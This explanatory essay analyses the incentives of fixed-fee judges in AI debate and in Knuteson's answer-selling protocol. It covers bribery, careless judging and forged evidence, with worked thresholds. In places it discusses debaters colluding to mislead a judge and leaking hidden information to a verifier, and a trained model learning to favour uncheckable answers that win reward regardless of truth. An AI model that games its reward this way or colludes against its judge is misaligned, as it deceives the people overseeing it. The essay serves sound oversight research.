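# Can reputation keep paid judges honest in AI debate and verification?

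## Who are the paid judges, and why is their fee fixed?

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. A person can see at a glance whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but cannot tell whether a proof of several thousand pages is sound, or whether a research agent ran hundreds of analyses and reported the most striking one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the problem as whether a limited overseer can still evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources. The problem matters as much in training as in use, because developers train many systems on people's verdicts about their output, and bad verdicts can train the systems to behave badly.

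In several of the proposed methods, a judge decides which side is right or whether the evidence suffices. The judge is a third party, usually less expert than the disputants, and some writers use the term arbiter, adjudicator or verifier. In a small trial, the person who wants the answer can be the judge. Larger-scale use requires hired judges, and some schemes pay them a fixed fee whatever the verdict. A fixed fee gives the judge no reason to favour one side, but it also gives no reason to be careful or to refuse a bribe. The schemes rely on the judge's hope of being hired again to provide those reasons, and it is an open question whether that hope is strong enough.

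### Debate, consultancy and verification protocols

The best-known method with a judge is AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum (one agent gains exactly what the other loses), and developers train both agents to win it. The method relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that withstands refutation.

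Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she resigns and Bob wins. She cannot switch to Hawaii, because an agent that changes its argument concedes the old one. The judge doesn't have to list or compare every destination, and considers only one line of argument, chosen by two strong opponents, instead of the whole tree of arguments they could have had.

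Irving and colleagues state this mathematically. Let H be the judge, a procedure that takes a statement and returns true or false in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. A judge alone can settle the questions H(q). A judge who checks a machine's answer x can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x)". With an opponent, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y)", so Alice wins only if her answer survives every objection. With enough rounds, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number. Bob says which half of the range she has miscounted, she restates her figures for that half, he picks a half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge adds and subtracts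 along the way and tests whether that number is prime.

Consultancy is debate without the opponent. One AI or person argues for one side, and the judge accepts or rejects the case. A consultant for Bali would have had no reason to bring up the passport. Experimenters use consultancy as a baseline. For instance, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the verdicts weak judges reach through debate with those they reach through consultancy or from the answer alone.

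Debate and consultancy are both verification protocols, which are sets of rules by which a less informed party decides whether to accept a better informed party's claim. Some of these protocols need no second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) works with interactive proofs, in which a single prover has to satisfy a weak verifier. In other protocols, a questioner pays for an answer and may have to report whether it was right, as in Bruce Knuteson's protocol, and an answerer can lose money if a judge rules the answer wrong.

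### Why no verdict may pay better than another

Suppose a judge earns $60 for ruling that an answer is right and $40 for ruling that it is wrong. The extra $20 gives the judge a reason to rule that the answer is right, whatever the evidence. Payment rules can also create a bias that nobody intended. For example, a judge who keeps a share of the loser's stake will lean against whichever side has staked more.

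In AI training, the damage would spread well beyond the single case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a human judgment at the end of a debate usually determines the reward for both debaters. If the judge favours "right", training rewards the answering AI for bold answers but doesn't reward the opposing AI for its objections. Irving and colleagues expect human time to be too expensive for every debate, and suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. A model trained on biased verdicts would repeat the bias in debates that no hired judge saw.

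Judges receive the same fee whatever their verdict. Paying only for correct verdicts would be ideal, but someone would have to know which verdicts are correct, and people use debate because that is hard to tell.

*Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano, 2020) proposes a way to fund such pay from the dispute itself. Paul Christiano wrote it in 2014, four years before he co-wrote the debate paper, and was thinking about how to delegate decisions to very intelligent machines. In its example, Alice thinks a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, Bob disagrees, and each wants to convince Judy. Judy has little time and less background knowledge, so she asks them to bet on what she will believe after hearing their arguments. If either refuses, she can treat the matter as settled and skip the hearing.

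Now suppose Alice and Bob both accept odds of 2:1, so that each risks $200 to win $100. Considered purely as a bet, this is worth taking only if the chance p of winning satisfies 100p > 200(1 − p), which means p is above two-thirds. Alice and Bob can't both have a chance that good, so at least one of them is overconfident or is paying for the opportunity to persuade. Judy takes both bets. Whichever side she decides for, she collects $200 from the loser and gives $100 to the winner. She keeps $100 either way, so her pay, in Christiano's words, "is independent of what she decides".

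He lets the stakes rise until either the two sides bet at nearly the same odds, and Judy reads a probability off those odds without a hearing, or the gap grows large enough to pay for her time, and she holds the hearing. The same method works for any smaller claim made along the way, such as whether a particular study deserves belief, so Judy hears only the disputes that are worth her time. Instead of money, Alice and Bob can bet "attention points", each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time. With N comparable claims, no single bet should exceed about 1/√N of the pool, or luck would count for too much. The scheme also rewards settlement. If Alice and Bob each think they have a 60% chance, the surplus from their disagreement goes to Judy in a hearing, so both do better by finding out for themselves who is right.

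On the forum LessWrong, cousin_it objected that the odds would reflect who was richer, and so more tolerant of risk, rather than the probability of anything. Christiano answered that the scheme needs only one side willing to risk as much as Judy's time hearing the case is worth. If neither side is willing, he said, Judy must risk her own attention by giving people a budget of minutes to bet with. Another commenter, lionhearted, doubted that he would offer even 80:1 on a proposition he was 99% sure of, because an opponent's willingness to take the other side would suggest that he had made a mistake.

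Cousin_it's other objection is more serious. On anything more complicated than a yes-or-no question, Alice and Bob can cooperate to mislead Judy, which is especially alarming if they are AIs. Christiano conceded much of this. He said the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, but if both want Judy to believe "yes", she is in trouble even on a yes-or-no question. He answered the objection about wealth by fixing the mechanism, but his answer about collusion rests on the hope that some experts will want to argue for the truth because it is the truth. If the debaters are AIs, developers would have to train some of them to want this.

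All of these objections concern Alice and Bob. Nobody in the thread asked whether Judy would decide honestly, and in the scheme as written nobody had to, because Judy herself wants to know about the minimum wage. If she rules carelessly or sells her verdict, she ends up with a false belief. A hired judge gives the verdict to a client, so although the $100 is the same, she lacks this reason to get the answer right. She might even gain from being hard to predict, since her profit comes from the gap between Alice's forecast of her verdict and Bob's.

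### The corrupt, the careless and the mistaken

A fixed fee leaves room for three quite different faults.

Suppose a judge earns a fee F for any ruling and is offered a bribe b for a dishonest one. An honest ruling pays F and a dishonest one pays F + b, so a judge with no scruples and nothing to lose later will accept any bribe above zero. Because the fee is the same whichever party wins, it gives the judge no reason to favor either side, so even a small bribe is enough to change the ruling.

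A judge who is paid a fixed fee F and spends effort worth c reading the evidence nets F − c, while a judge who tosses a coin nets F. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) calls a fixed reward "insufficient" for anonymous jurors in blockchain disputes, because they can vote at random without looking at the case. It proposes replacing the fixed reward with payments that depend in some way on the vote.

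An honest but mistaken judge reads everything and refuses bribes but still reaches the wrong verdict. Such mistakes are especially harmful in debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Even trained judges are prone to hindsight bias and to anchoring (sticking too close to the first figure they hear). Irving and colleagues worry most about belief bias, which is rating an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to those who test well, and providing better instructions and practice.

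Reputation is what potential clients believe about a judge and the work they give or withhold as a result. It discourages corruption and carelessness because both are choices, and a judge who expects to lose future work has a reason to avoid them. Fear of losing clients can also make a judge try harder, but that doesn't prevent mistakes by a judge who is already trying. Clients may eventually stop hiring a judge who makes mistakes, which improves the pool of judges but doesn't help the current case. A client who sees one wrong verdict usually can't tell whether it came from a bribe, carelessness or an honest mistake.

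### Debate theory takes the judge's honesty for granted

Irving and colleagues give their judge demanding instructions. A sample instruction is to award the win to the agent who "said the most useful true thing". The judge should reward an agent for admitting ignorance only if the agent also shows that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise an agent could win every debate by claiming that nobody can know the answer. The judge should punish a misleading move once the opponent has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. One exposed flaw should be enough to lose, however convincing the rest of that agent's case is. Each instruction takes effort to follow, and some go against a judge's inclinations. The paper discusses at length whether people can judge this way, but it gives no reason why a hired judge would make the effort.

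The question of pay doesn't arise in the mathematics, because the judge, H, is a procedure and has no income. Irving and colleagues say in their conclusion that they model judges as "limited but free of error". The judge in their one finished experiment had no income either. Two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to an image classifier that served as judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The experimenters had trained it beforehand and held it fixed, so the agents could mislead it but had no way to bribe it.

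Kovařík and Carey (2019) came closest to the problem in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In a list of obstacles that a realistic debate might face, they briefly note that debaters could try to manipulate the judge by bribery or coercion, and that a debater need not be able to keep the promise or carry out the threat, as long as the judge believes it. They model the judge as a setting of the game, explicitly "not as a player", and leave judges with biased starting beliefs to future work.

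The usual safeguard against cheating in debate is that the other debater will point it out. Irving and colleagues rely on this when they consider an agent that tries to take over the judge's mind through the text. It fails against bribery, because Bob would be reporting the bribe to the judge who took it. His complaint is useful only if somebody else reads the transcript and can act on it.

A few later works consider the evaluator's incentives. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) observes that an AI serving as a neutral magistrate would itself need an incentive to seek the truth, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve. *Safety Cases* (2024) raises the possibility that human regulators collude with the AI systems they evaluate, but finds some reassurance in the fact that people have more to lose than to gain from helping AI systems seize power. That is reasonable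 for a takeover, but it doesn't apply to a judge who handles many routine disputes and is secretly offered a bribe on one of them.

The theory papers of 2026 keep this assumption. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the demand on the judge's time by counting how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect to decide correctly, but it doesn't consider the judge's motive. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to each question, and report that all earlier theoretical work on debate did the same. They want to see the black box relaxed, but their aim is to make protocols more powerful.

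Their own protocol shows how much one small ruling can decide. Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the published papers on a subject support her conclusion, when a majority do not. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks at random from those she counts in her favour, he has a chance of at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 of picking a misdescribed one. The dispute then moves to that paper and divides again, until a human rules on a single sub-claim. After d such steps, the chance of catching the lie in one run is at least (1/4)^d, and the parties repeat the run until discovery is nearly certain. An honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss proves she lied. This no longer holds if a corruptible person replaces the oracle. A judge bribed by Bob needs to misrule only once to make a truthful Alice lose, whereas a judge bribed by Alice must misrule every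 time one of her false claims comes up.

Some versions of the theory allow the oracle to be noisy. In the protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse, it answers each question at random with fixed odds, independently each time, and the verifier averages many samples. This is a tolerable model of an honest person who wavers, but not of one who takes bribes. Bribes turn up where a false ruling is worth most, so averaging will not remove them. Holland and colleagues worry instead that a debater can win honestly while choosing among true arguments to pass the verifier hidden information, a little in each round. The verifier in their scenario follows the protocol throughout, but a channel that can carry hidden information could presumably also carry the offer of a bribe.

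*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) assumes an even less trustworthy verifier, which may cooperate with the second debater against the first. But this puts the first debater's secret at risk, not the verdict.

Designers of blockchain systems with paid judges start from the opposite assumption. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022), a plan for reversing fraudulent transactions, would remove judges who vote late or keep siding with an extreme minority. It treats bribery as a separate and harder problem, which it partly addresses by keeping the judges' identities secret until they have voted. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, calculates the cost of bribing its judges. Each of the q judges stakes 1/q of the job's value, and a briber needs two-thirds of them, rounded up, so the bribes for a $100,000 job come to between $67,000 and $80,000. That figure depends on the stakes,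 and a judge on a plain fixed fee has staked nothing, so bribing one costs whatever the judge expects to lose in future work.

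## What tempts a questioner to make an unjustified claim, and what stops it?

The physicist Bruce Knuteson (2016), in *Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange*, designed a protocol for selling scientific information that depends on a judge who is paid a fixed fee. The judge has a smaller job than in a debate, because she decides only whether the questioner, who bought the answer, has produced enough evidence to show that it was right or wrong. A questioner who produces no evidence loses money. If she can't check the answer, or doesn't bother to, she may be able to get her money back by making the evidence up, and only the judge is in a position to stop her.

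### Selling an answer without showing it first

Knuteson imagines two scientists who have never met. One has discovered an unpublished property of a molecule and would sell the information for $100,000. The other has spent years looking for a cure for a rare disease and would pay that much for information that helped. But she wants to know that the information is useful and accurate before she pays. The only way to convince her is to reveal it, and then she has no reason to pay.

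Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains why keeping the information hidden doesn't solve it. Buyers who can't inspect what they are buying pay an average price, sellers of the best information leave because that price is too low, and eventually only worthless information is for sale. One remedy is to let the buyer inspect the information and then forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) tries this in a simulated marketplace, where AI agents inspect information on a buyer's behalf and can be made to forget it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) treats the choice of what to buy as a new decision, for which the buyer can buy further information, and so on. In Knuteson's scheme, the buyer sees the answer only after she has paid, and the seller loses money if it is wrong.

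The questioner and the answerer first agree on a question and on the kind of answer that counts. In the example, a valid answer must be "a molecule, fully specified in its structure". Otherwise the questioner might pay for a true but useless answer, such as that the molecule resembles one in insect droppings. The judge decides whether the answer is of the agreed kind. If it isn't, the answerer loses money, according to Knuteson (2016) in *The Solution to Science's Replication Crisis*. The parties also agree on a deadline for establishing whether the answer was right. Only the judge knows the parties' identities, so the questioner can ask without looking ignorant and the answerer can be blunt without giving offence.

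The job of finding out whether the answer was right then falls to the questioner, because the judge lacks the resources and the answerer would always say it was right. The questioner will be using the answer, so she should eventually discover whether it works. She pays a deposit at the start and gets it back if, by the deadline, she reports that the answer was right or wrong and convinces the judge beyond reasonable doubt.

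The judge's fee is fixed, so neither client need fear that she profits by ruling against them. The questioner pays the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, because an answerer wouldn't take part if the questioner could profit from her loss. In some cases this leaves money that none of the three can have, which they agree in advance to give to charity. Knuteson says the "charity" can be anyone except those three, but presumably it also shouldn't be anyone the judge cares about, or she would have a reason to turn down evidence.

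In his worked example, the questioner gives the judge $100 for the answer and a $100 deposit. The answerer gives the judge the answer and a $50 stake. The judge keeps $50 of the price and passes the answer on. The questioner gets her deposit back if she shows either that the answer was right or that it was wrong. If she shows it was right, the answerer gets her stake back plus the remaining $50 of the price. If she shows it was wrong, the stake and the remaining $50 go to charity. If she shows neither, the answerer gets her stake back, and the deposit and the remaining $50 go to charity.

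| By the deadline, the answer is | Questioner | Answerer | Judge | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown right | −$100 | +$50 | +$50 | $0 |
| shown wrong | −$100 | −$50 | +$50 | +$100 |
| not shown either way | −$200 | $0 | +$50 | +$150 |

The questioner gets the answer in every case, whether or not it is useful. If the questioner checks, an answerer with a chance p of being right expects to make 50p − 50(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only when p is above one half. Knuteson wants the $50 penalty for a wrong answer because someone who can make money but can't lose any has a reason to answer every question, "whether or not she knows anything".

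He acknowledges that the protocol suits simple questions with an agreed set of possible answers, and only when the questioner will eventually be able to tell whether the answer was right. It makes wrong answers costly but doesn't rule them out. He also concedes that interests outside the deal can lead an answerer to give a wrong answer on purpose, or a questioner to lie about the answer she received. For example, a rival company might willingly lose $50 to mislead a competitor.

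### When is it cheaper to invent the evidence?

Once the answer arrives, the questioner's $100 is spent whatever happens, and only the deposit is still at stake. She can check the answer and report what she finds, invent a result, or do nothing and lose the deposit. Knuteson writes that a questioner who can't verify the answer has an economic incentive to "make something up" and to support it with fake evidence. He replies that the judge can reject her claim, and that the judge's "continuing business interest" depends on assessing evidence consistently and objectively.

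He doesn't put numbers on this, but the comparison is easy to work out. The calculations from here on are not Knuteson's.

Let D be the deposit, v the cost of checking the answer and c the cost of inventing evidence. Suppose the judge accepts real evidence with probability r and invented evidence with probability q. On average, checking is worth rD − v to the questioner and inventing is worth qD − c. Checking is therefore the better choice when

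(r − q)D > v − c.

The left-hand side is how much more of the deposit she can expect to recover with real evidence, and the right-hand side is how much more the real evidence costs her.

Suppose a questioner wins a $100 deposit if the judge accepts her evidence. A check costs her $80, a forgery costs $10, and the judge accepts real evidence 95% of the time. Checking is then worth $95 − $80 = $15 on average. If the judge accepts 30% of forgeries, forging is worth $30 − $10 = $20, so she does better by cheating. If the judge accepts only 20%, forging is worth $10, so she does better by checking. The two are equal at 25%. Her honesty therefore depends on whether the judge catches 70% or 80% of forgeries, a difference a client would have trouble detecting.

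The $80 may be too high for the cases Knuteson had in mind. A drug company that buys the name of a molecule will probably test it anyway, because it wants the drug, so the only added cost of reporting is writing up the result. If that costs $10, the same as a forgery, honesty pays better with any judge who is more likely to accept real evidence than fake. The temptation is strongest when the judge still holds the $100 but the questioner has lost interest in the answer, perhaps because the company has cancelled the project or the answer came too late to be useful.

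A questioner can also cheat without inventing anything. She might run one rough test for $25 and describe it as a thorough one. If the judge accepts such reports 60% of the time, she makes $60 − $25 = $35 on average, which is more than she would make from either the proper check or the forgery.

A questioner who can't check the answer can either invent a claim or do nothing. Doing nothing recovers nothing, so inventing is profitable whenever qD > c. If the judge accepts 20% of forgeries, a questioner who could check the answer would do so, but one who can't gains $10 on average by inventing.

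A larger deposit makes forgery more tempting. If the deposit is $200 instead of $100, the average gain from forgery rises from $10 to $30. Forgery would be unprofitable only if the judge accepted fewer than one forgery in ten with the smaller deposit, or fewer than one in twenty with the larger. For the two scientists in Knuteson's story, a deposit equal to the price would be $100,000. A fake laboratory report that cost $1,000 would then be worth sending if the judge accepted more than one in a hundred.

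Knuteson says the deposit should be large enough to make the questioner report, but not so large that it scares her away. Forgery sets another upper limit. To make checking worthwhile, D must be above v/r, which is about $84 in the example. To make forgery unprofitable for someone who can't check, D must be below c/q. Both are possible only if

q/r < c/v.

Here c/v is one-eighth, so the judge must be more than eight times as likely to accept real evidence as fake. If she isn't, no deposit works for both a questioner who can check and one who can't. The judge may not know at the start which one she is dealing with.

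The questioner loses her whole deposit whether she tries a forgery and fails or stays silent, so the protocol itself adds no penalty for getting caught. She may fear other consequences, such as a fraud charge or the judge's refusal to deal with her again, and c should include them.

Almost everything therefore depends on how well the judge tells real evidence from fake, which takes effort. If she asks for the raw data, calls the laboratory or has someone repeat a measurement, she pays for it out of her $50. Suppose $20 of extra work would reduce the share of forgeries she accepts from 30% to 10%. She would lose $20 by doing it, unless it brought her more clients.

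### Would the clients want a strict judge?

The judge's clients are questioners and answerers. A questioner who can't check her answer loses $200 if she sends no evidence, and the answerer breaks even. If she falsely reports that the answer was right and the judge believes her, she recovers her $100 deposit and the answerer makes $50. Together they are $150 better off than if she had sent no evidence, and the charity is $150 worse off. They don't need to conspire or even know each other's names, because the questioner lies to get her own deposit back and the answerer profits without doing anything.

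The questioner would also recover her deposit by falsely reporting that the answer was wrong, but the answerer would then lose her $50 stake, and might protest if she had good grounds for her answer. The answerer is unlikely to protest at being told she was right, and the charity doesn't know that it has lost anything, so a questioner who is going to invent a result might as well report that the answer was right.

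Both clients therefore want a lenient judge, at least for reports that the answer was right. The answerer wants her to be strict about reports that it was wrong. A judge who wants both clients to come back has a reason to accept reports of "right" with little scrutiny and to examine reports of "wrong" closely. The fixed fee was supposed to stop her favouring one verdict, but her need for clients can bring the bias back.

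The same $150, three times the judge's fee, could also fund a bribe. The judge is the only person who knows both parties and could collect from both. Ordinarily a judge has to weigh a bribe against the profit she expects from being hired again, but here neither client has a reason to punish her for taking it.

Knuteson's protocol gives outsiders no chance to object either, because it keeps the parties anonymous and sends the answer only to the questioner. By contrast, Reality.eth, a blockchain service for settling questions, lets people stake money against an answer they think is false.

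There is a good argument on the other side. Before she buys anything, a questioner who needs a true answer should want the judge to be strict, because careless answerers do well under a lenient one. Suppose half of all questioners check properly and can always prove the result, while the other half invent reports that the answer was right, and the judge accepts 30% of those. An answerer with a chance p of being right expects

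½ × 50(2p − 1) + ½ × 0.3 × 50

dollars. She breaks even at p = 35%, instead of the 50% she would need if everyone checked. If the judge accepted every invented report, somebody who was almost certainly wrong could answer any question without expecting a loss. Leniency would fill the exchange with guesses, and serious questioners would leave or look for a stricter judge.

This gives Knuteson's reply some force, but the reply requires questioners to think about the exchange as a whole. A questioner wants the judge to be strict with other people, but she would like an exception for herself when she is stuck with an answer she can't check. She notices whether she got her own deposit back and doesn't see the rulings in strangers' cases. The reply works best for clients who buy many answers and have real uses for them, since they will suffer if the answers get worse. It is much weaker for someone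 who buys one answer and never returns.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Knuteson also describes a variant that removes the questioner's temptation. It applies when she can say at the outset exactly how to test any answer, and the judge can easily run the test. All three agree that the judge will run it and that the result will be final. The questioner then has nothing left to report, so the judge can return her deposit immediately. Because she no longer has a say in the result, she can also get her $100 back if the answer is wrong.

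If the answer passes, the questioner pays $100, and the answerer and the judge get $50 each, as before. If the answer fails, the questioner pays nothing and the answerer's lost stake covers the judge's fee. No money is left over for a charity.

The variant also ensures that every false ruling takes money from a client. A false "right" costs the questioner $100, and a false "wrong" costs the answerer $100, because she loses $50 instead of making $50. Whichever client loses knows what the test was, may be able to repeat it, and has a reason to complain or go elsewhere. This makes Knuteson's appeal to the judge's interest in keeping clients much more convincing than in the original version, where the loser could be a charity that knew nothing about the case.

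The variant doesn't make the judge honest by itself. Either client might pay her up to $100 for a false ruling, and she could save effort by announcing a result without running the test. The variant also covers fewer questions, because the questioner has to know in advance what would count as success, and the test has to be cheap enough for a judge to run on a $50 fee.

### Kn-X and its critics

Knuteson built Kn-X, an online exchange, to put the protocol into practice. In *Figuring out a handshake*, Knuteson (2017) recalls leaving the MIT physics faculty in 2008 for a Manhattan hedge fund, where he saw Lehman Brothers collapse. He blamed financial crises on people who win a lot when their bets succeed and lose little when they fail. He thought academics had similar incentives, because publications bring grants and promotions while the penalties for being wrong are often vague and distant.

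He had high hopes for the exchange. In *The Solution to Science's Replication Crisis*, he imagines a company about to spend a year and a million dollars on a project inspired by a published result. It could first spend ten days and $10,000 on a few questions to check whether the result was sound. He expected the most useful and reliable findings to move gradually from journals to the exchange. He devotes one sentence to the judge's honesty, writing that her ongoing business gives her "a clear monetary incentive" to be reasonable and objective.

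Kn-X was a for-profit business that used an extended version of the protocol, on which Knuteson had a patent pending. He credits the business with helping him test and refine the rules. But in his articles he doesn't report how many sales it made, how often questioners sent in evidence, or how often the judge rejected that evidence. Those figures would test his reply far better than any calculation. He was still directing readers to the site in January 2017, and it is unclear what happened to it afterwards.

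In the blog post *Capitalist science*, the statistician Andrew Gelman found the proposal interesting but doubted that it would suit his own research, which is mostly interpretation and description and makes few claims that are simply true or false. He mentioned prediction markets, where people bet on whether a claim will turn out to be true, as a related effort. Knuteson answered that prices in those markets are public, whereas the people in industry he had spoken to were more willing to pay for information that stayed private. He added that buyers wanted to ask more than true-or-false questions.

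Several of Gelman's readers were harsher. One, Erik, objected that the protocol assumes a buyer who wants the truth. A tobacco company would pay for "evidence" that smoking is harmless and support it with more bad evidence. This is another case of a questioner falsely saying "right", but with a motive much larger than a $100 deposit, and neither the questioner nor the answerer would want the judge to look closely. Erik also suggested that a seller could work through a shell company and let it go bankrupt if the answer proved wrong. That objection is weaker, because the judge already holds the stake and bankruptcy wouldn't return it to the seller.

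Another reader, Anoneuoid, asked how the questioner could tell that an answer was right without buying a second answer from somebody else. At Knuteson's example prices, a second answer would cost $100, the full amount the deposit would return, and the buyer would then have another answer to verify. Anoneuoid also pointed out that some questions can't be answered with the information available, and that the questioner and the judge may not realise this. Knuteson's rule about checkable questions doesn't help if they find out only after payment.

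Anoneuoid also thought the arbiter needn't be involved unless there was a dispute. That would save the judge a good deal of time, but it would remove the only safeguard against a false "right", since the questioner and the answerer have nothing to dispute in that case. Knuteson's version has faults, but it requires somebody to look at the evidence even when both clients are happy.

The most practical complaint was about PayPal, which Kn-X used for payments. A buyer could receive an answer and then ask PayPal to reverse the charge, but the seller couldn't take the information back. Anoneuoid expected that the exchange would have to cover sellers' losses and raise its fees. If a disappointed questioner can reverse the payment, the judge also risks losing money whenever she rejects a claim, so her fee is no longer the same whatever she decides.

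A reader who worked in the pharmaceutical industry, mark k, questioned whether the protocol suited the information companies want. He said companies will act on something with a 5–10% chance of success, and he expected academics rather than companies to fear the risk. An answerer who stakes $50 to win $50 needs a better than even chance of being right, so she would not offer an answer that unlikely. She would need a prize nine times her stake to sell an answer with a 10% chance of being right.

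He also doubted that Knuteson's examples were the hard questions. He said that testing whether a chemical binds to a target doesn't take long, and that the usual difficulty is finding out whether the binding causes the chemical's observed effect. A questioner who agreed on a binding test in advance could get a prompt, honest ruling and still not know whether the binding causes the effect.

### If the answerer is an AI

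Knuteson designed the protocol for "very human buyers and sellers", and an AI model has no $50 of its own to lose. Its developer can put up the stake, but the model will become more careful only if the developer also trains it on the results, rewarding answers that the judge accepts as right and penalising those she accepts as wrong. If she wrongly accepts an answer as right, that training makes the model more likely to give similar answers to other people.

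It could also teach the model to prefer answers that nobody can check. Suppose every questioner who can't check an answer reports "right" anyway, and the judge accepts 30% of these reports. An uncheckable answer then earns 0.3 × $50 = $15 on average, whether or not it is true. A checkable answer earns that much on average only if it has at least a 65% chance of being right. Whenever the model is less confident than that, training will favour the uncheckable answer. A human expert might notice the same opportunity, but a model answers so many questions in training that it could pick up the habit without anyone intending it.

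Anonymity also becomes less useful, because a model doesn't need protection from embarrassment. A questioner who seeks a second opinion also needs to know whether it comes from another copy of the same model, which may repeat the mistake.

The restriction to checkable questions is the greatest obstacle, since scalable oversight is meant for work that is hard to check. Some of that work becomes checkable with time, for example when a program crashes or a compound fails in the laboratory, and a late enough deadline would let the questioner report honestly. But a client who has bought a proof of several thousand pages may never be able to tell whether it is sound, and she will still want her deposit back.

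## When is future work worth more to a judge than a dishonest verdict?

Knuteson relied on the judge's "continuing business interest" to make her reject invented evidence. The strength of that interest depends on how much she earns from each case, how long she expects to keep working, and how likely clients are to find out about a bad verdict.

### The honesty condition

Suppose a judge gets a fee f for each case and spends k on judging it carefully, where k includes whatever she could have earned elsewhere in the same time. She makes f − k. A dollar of profit on her next case is worth a little less to her than a dollar today, because it comes later and because the work may dry up for reasons that have nothing to do with her conduct. Let δ, the discount factor, be what that later dollar is worth now. If clients keep hiring her, her future work is worth

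V = δ(f − k) + δ²(f − k) + δ³(f − k) + … = δ(f − k)/(1 − δ).

Now suppose she can gain g by giving a bad verdict, and let p be the detection probability, the chance that the people who decide whether to hire her again recognise the verdict as bad. If she refuses, she makes f − k today and keeps V. If she accepts, she makes f − k + g today and keeps V with probability 1 − p. Refusing is at least as good when

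g ≤ pV.

If a judge charges $50, as in Knuteson's example, careful work costs her $30, and her discount factor is 0.99, V is 0.99 × $20 ÷ 0.01 = $1,980. If clients detect one bad verdict in twenty, she will cheat for more than $99. That threshold rises to $990 if they detect half. Even if they detect every one, she will cheat for more than $1,980.

The bribe can be smaller than these limits because a judge who has sold her verdict doesn't need to read the evidence, which saves her $30. At p = 0.05, a bribe of $70 is enough. In Knuteson's protocol, the questioner and the answerer together gain $150 when the judge accepts a false report that the answer was right, so they could afford a bribe twice as large.

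The number of cases a judge hears matters as much as her fee. If she hears a hundred cases a year, discounts the future at 5% a year and doesn't expect to lose work for other reasons, her future work is worth about $41,000. If she hears one case a year on the same terms, it is worth $400, and at p = 0.05 she would give a dishonest verdict for anything over $20.

### Skipping the work

Even without a bribe, a judge has a reason to be careless, because she saves the $30 whenever she skips the reading and her verdict may still be right.

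Suppose a judge's careless verdicts are wrong 30% of the time and her careful ones never are. At p = 0.05, skipping the reading gives her a 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% chance of losing future work worth $1,980, an expected loss of $29.70. Skipping also saves her $30, which is slightly more than that loss, so she skips the reading.

The same comparison over a whole career shows why. If δ reflects only the risk that the work ends, a careful judge can expect about a hundred cases at a profit of $20 each, or $2,000. A careless judge can expect about forty cases before clients catch her or the work ends, but she makes $50 on each, or about $2,012.

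In this example, another 25 cents on the fee would make her careful. But if she can guess right 90% of the time from a quick look, skipping the reading risks only $9.90, and the fee would have to rise to about $91 before careful work paid better than guessing. The 10% she gets wrong probably include the cases where a skilled debater has hidden a flaw, which are the cases where people most need a judge.

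### What the condition takes for granted

This calculation assumes that the judge cares only about money. A judge with a conscience would stay honest for longer. It also assumes that she expects her fee and costs to stay the same forever, that one detected bad verdict ends her career immediately, and that clients never mistake a good verdict for a bad one.

Mistaken complaints make a judge much easier to corrupt. If clients wrongly condemn 2% of honest verdicts and still detect 5% of bad ones, cheating adds only three percentage points to her chance of losing her work. The value of that future work, V, also falls from $1,980 to about $660, because she may well lose it even if she is honest. A gain of $20 is then enough to corrupt her.

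Delay also weakens the threat of losing future work. If a bad verdict comes to light a hundred cases later, the loss is worth only $725 to her today, and the limit at p = 0.05 falls from $99 to $36. Shapiro (1982) argues more generally in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation rewards sellers for quality only after a lag, so it can work only imperfectly.

The condition also assumes that clients leave once they know a judge has been dishonest. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, model an online market in which clients sometimes put up with bad service because the trustworthy alternative costs more. The better the alternative, the less a provider can cheat and still keep its clients. A client with only one qualified judge available may have to keep hiring her.

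### When she has too little to lose

The table below changes one feature of the original example at a time. The amounts are rounded.

| | Future income at risk | Limit on g at p = 0.05 | Limit on g at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1,980 | $99 | $990 |
| Fee of $35 instead of $50 | $495 | $25 | $248 |
| Five more cases before she retires | $97 | $5 | $49 |
| She can start again under a new name after ten unpaid cases | $473 | $24 | $237 |

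Cutting the fee by 30% cuts the limit by three-quarters, because the limit depends on her profit rather than the whole fee. Clients who always choose the cheapest judge will push the fee towards the cost of careful work. At that fee, V is zero and she has no financial reason to refuse any bribe.

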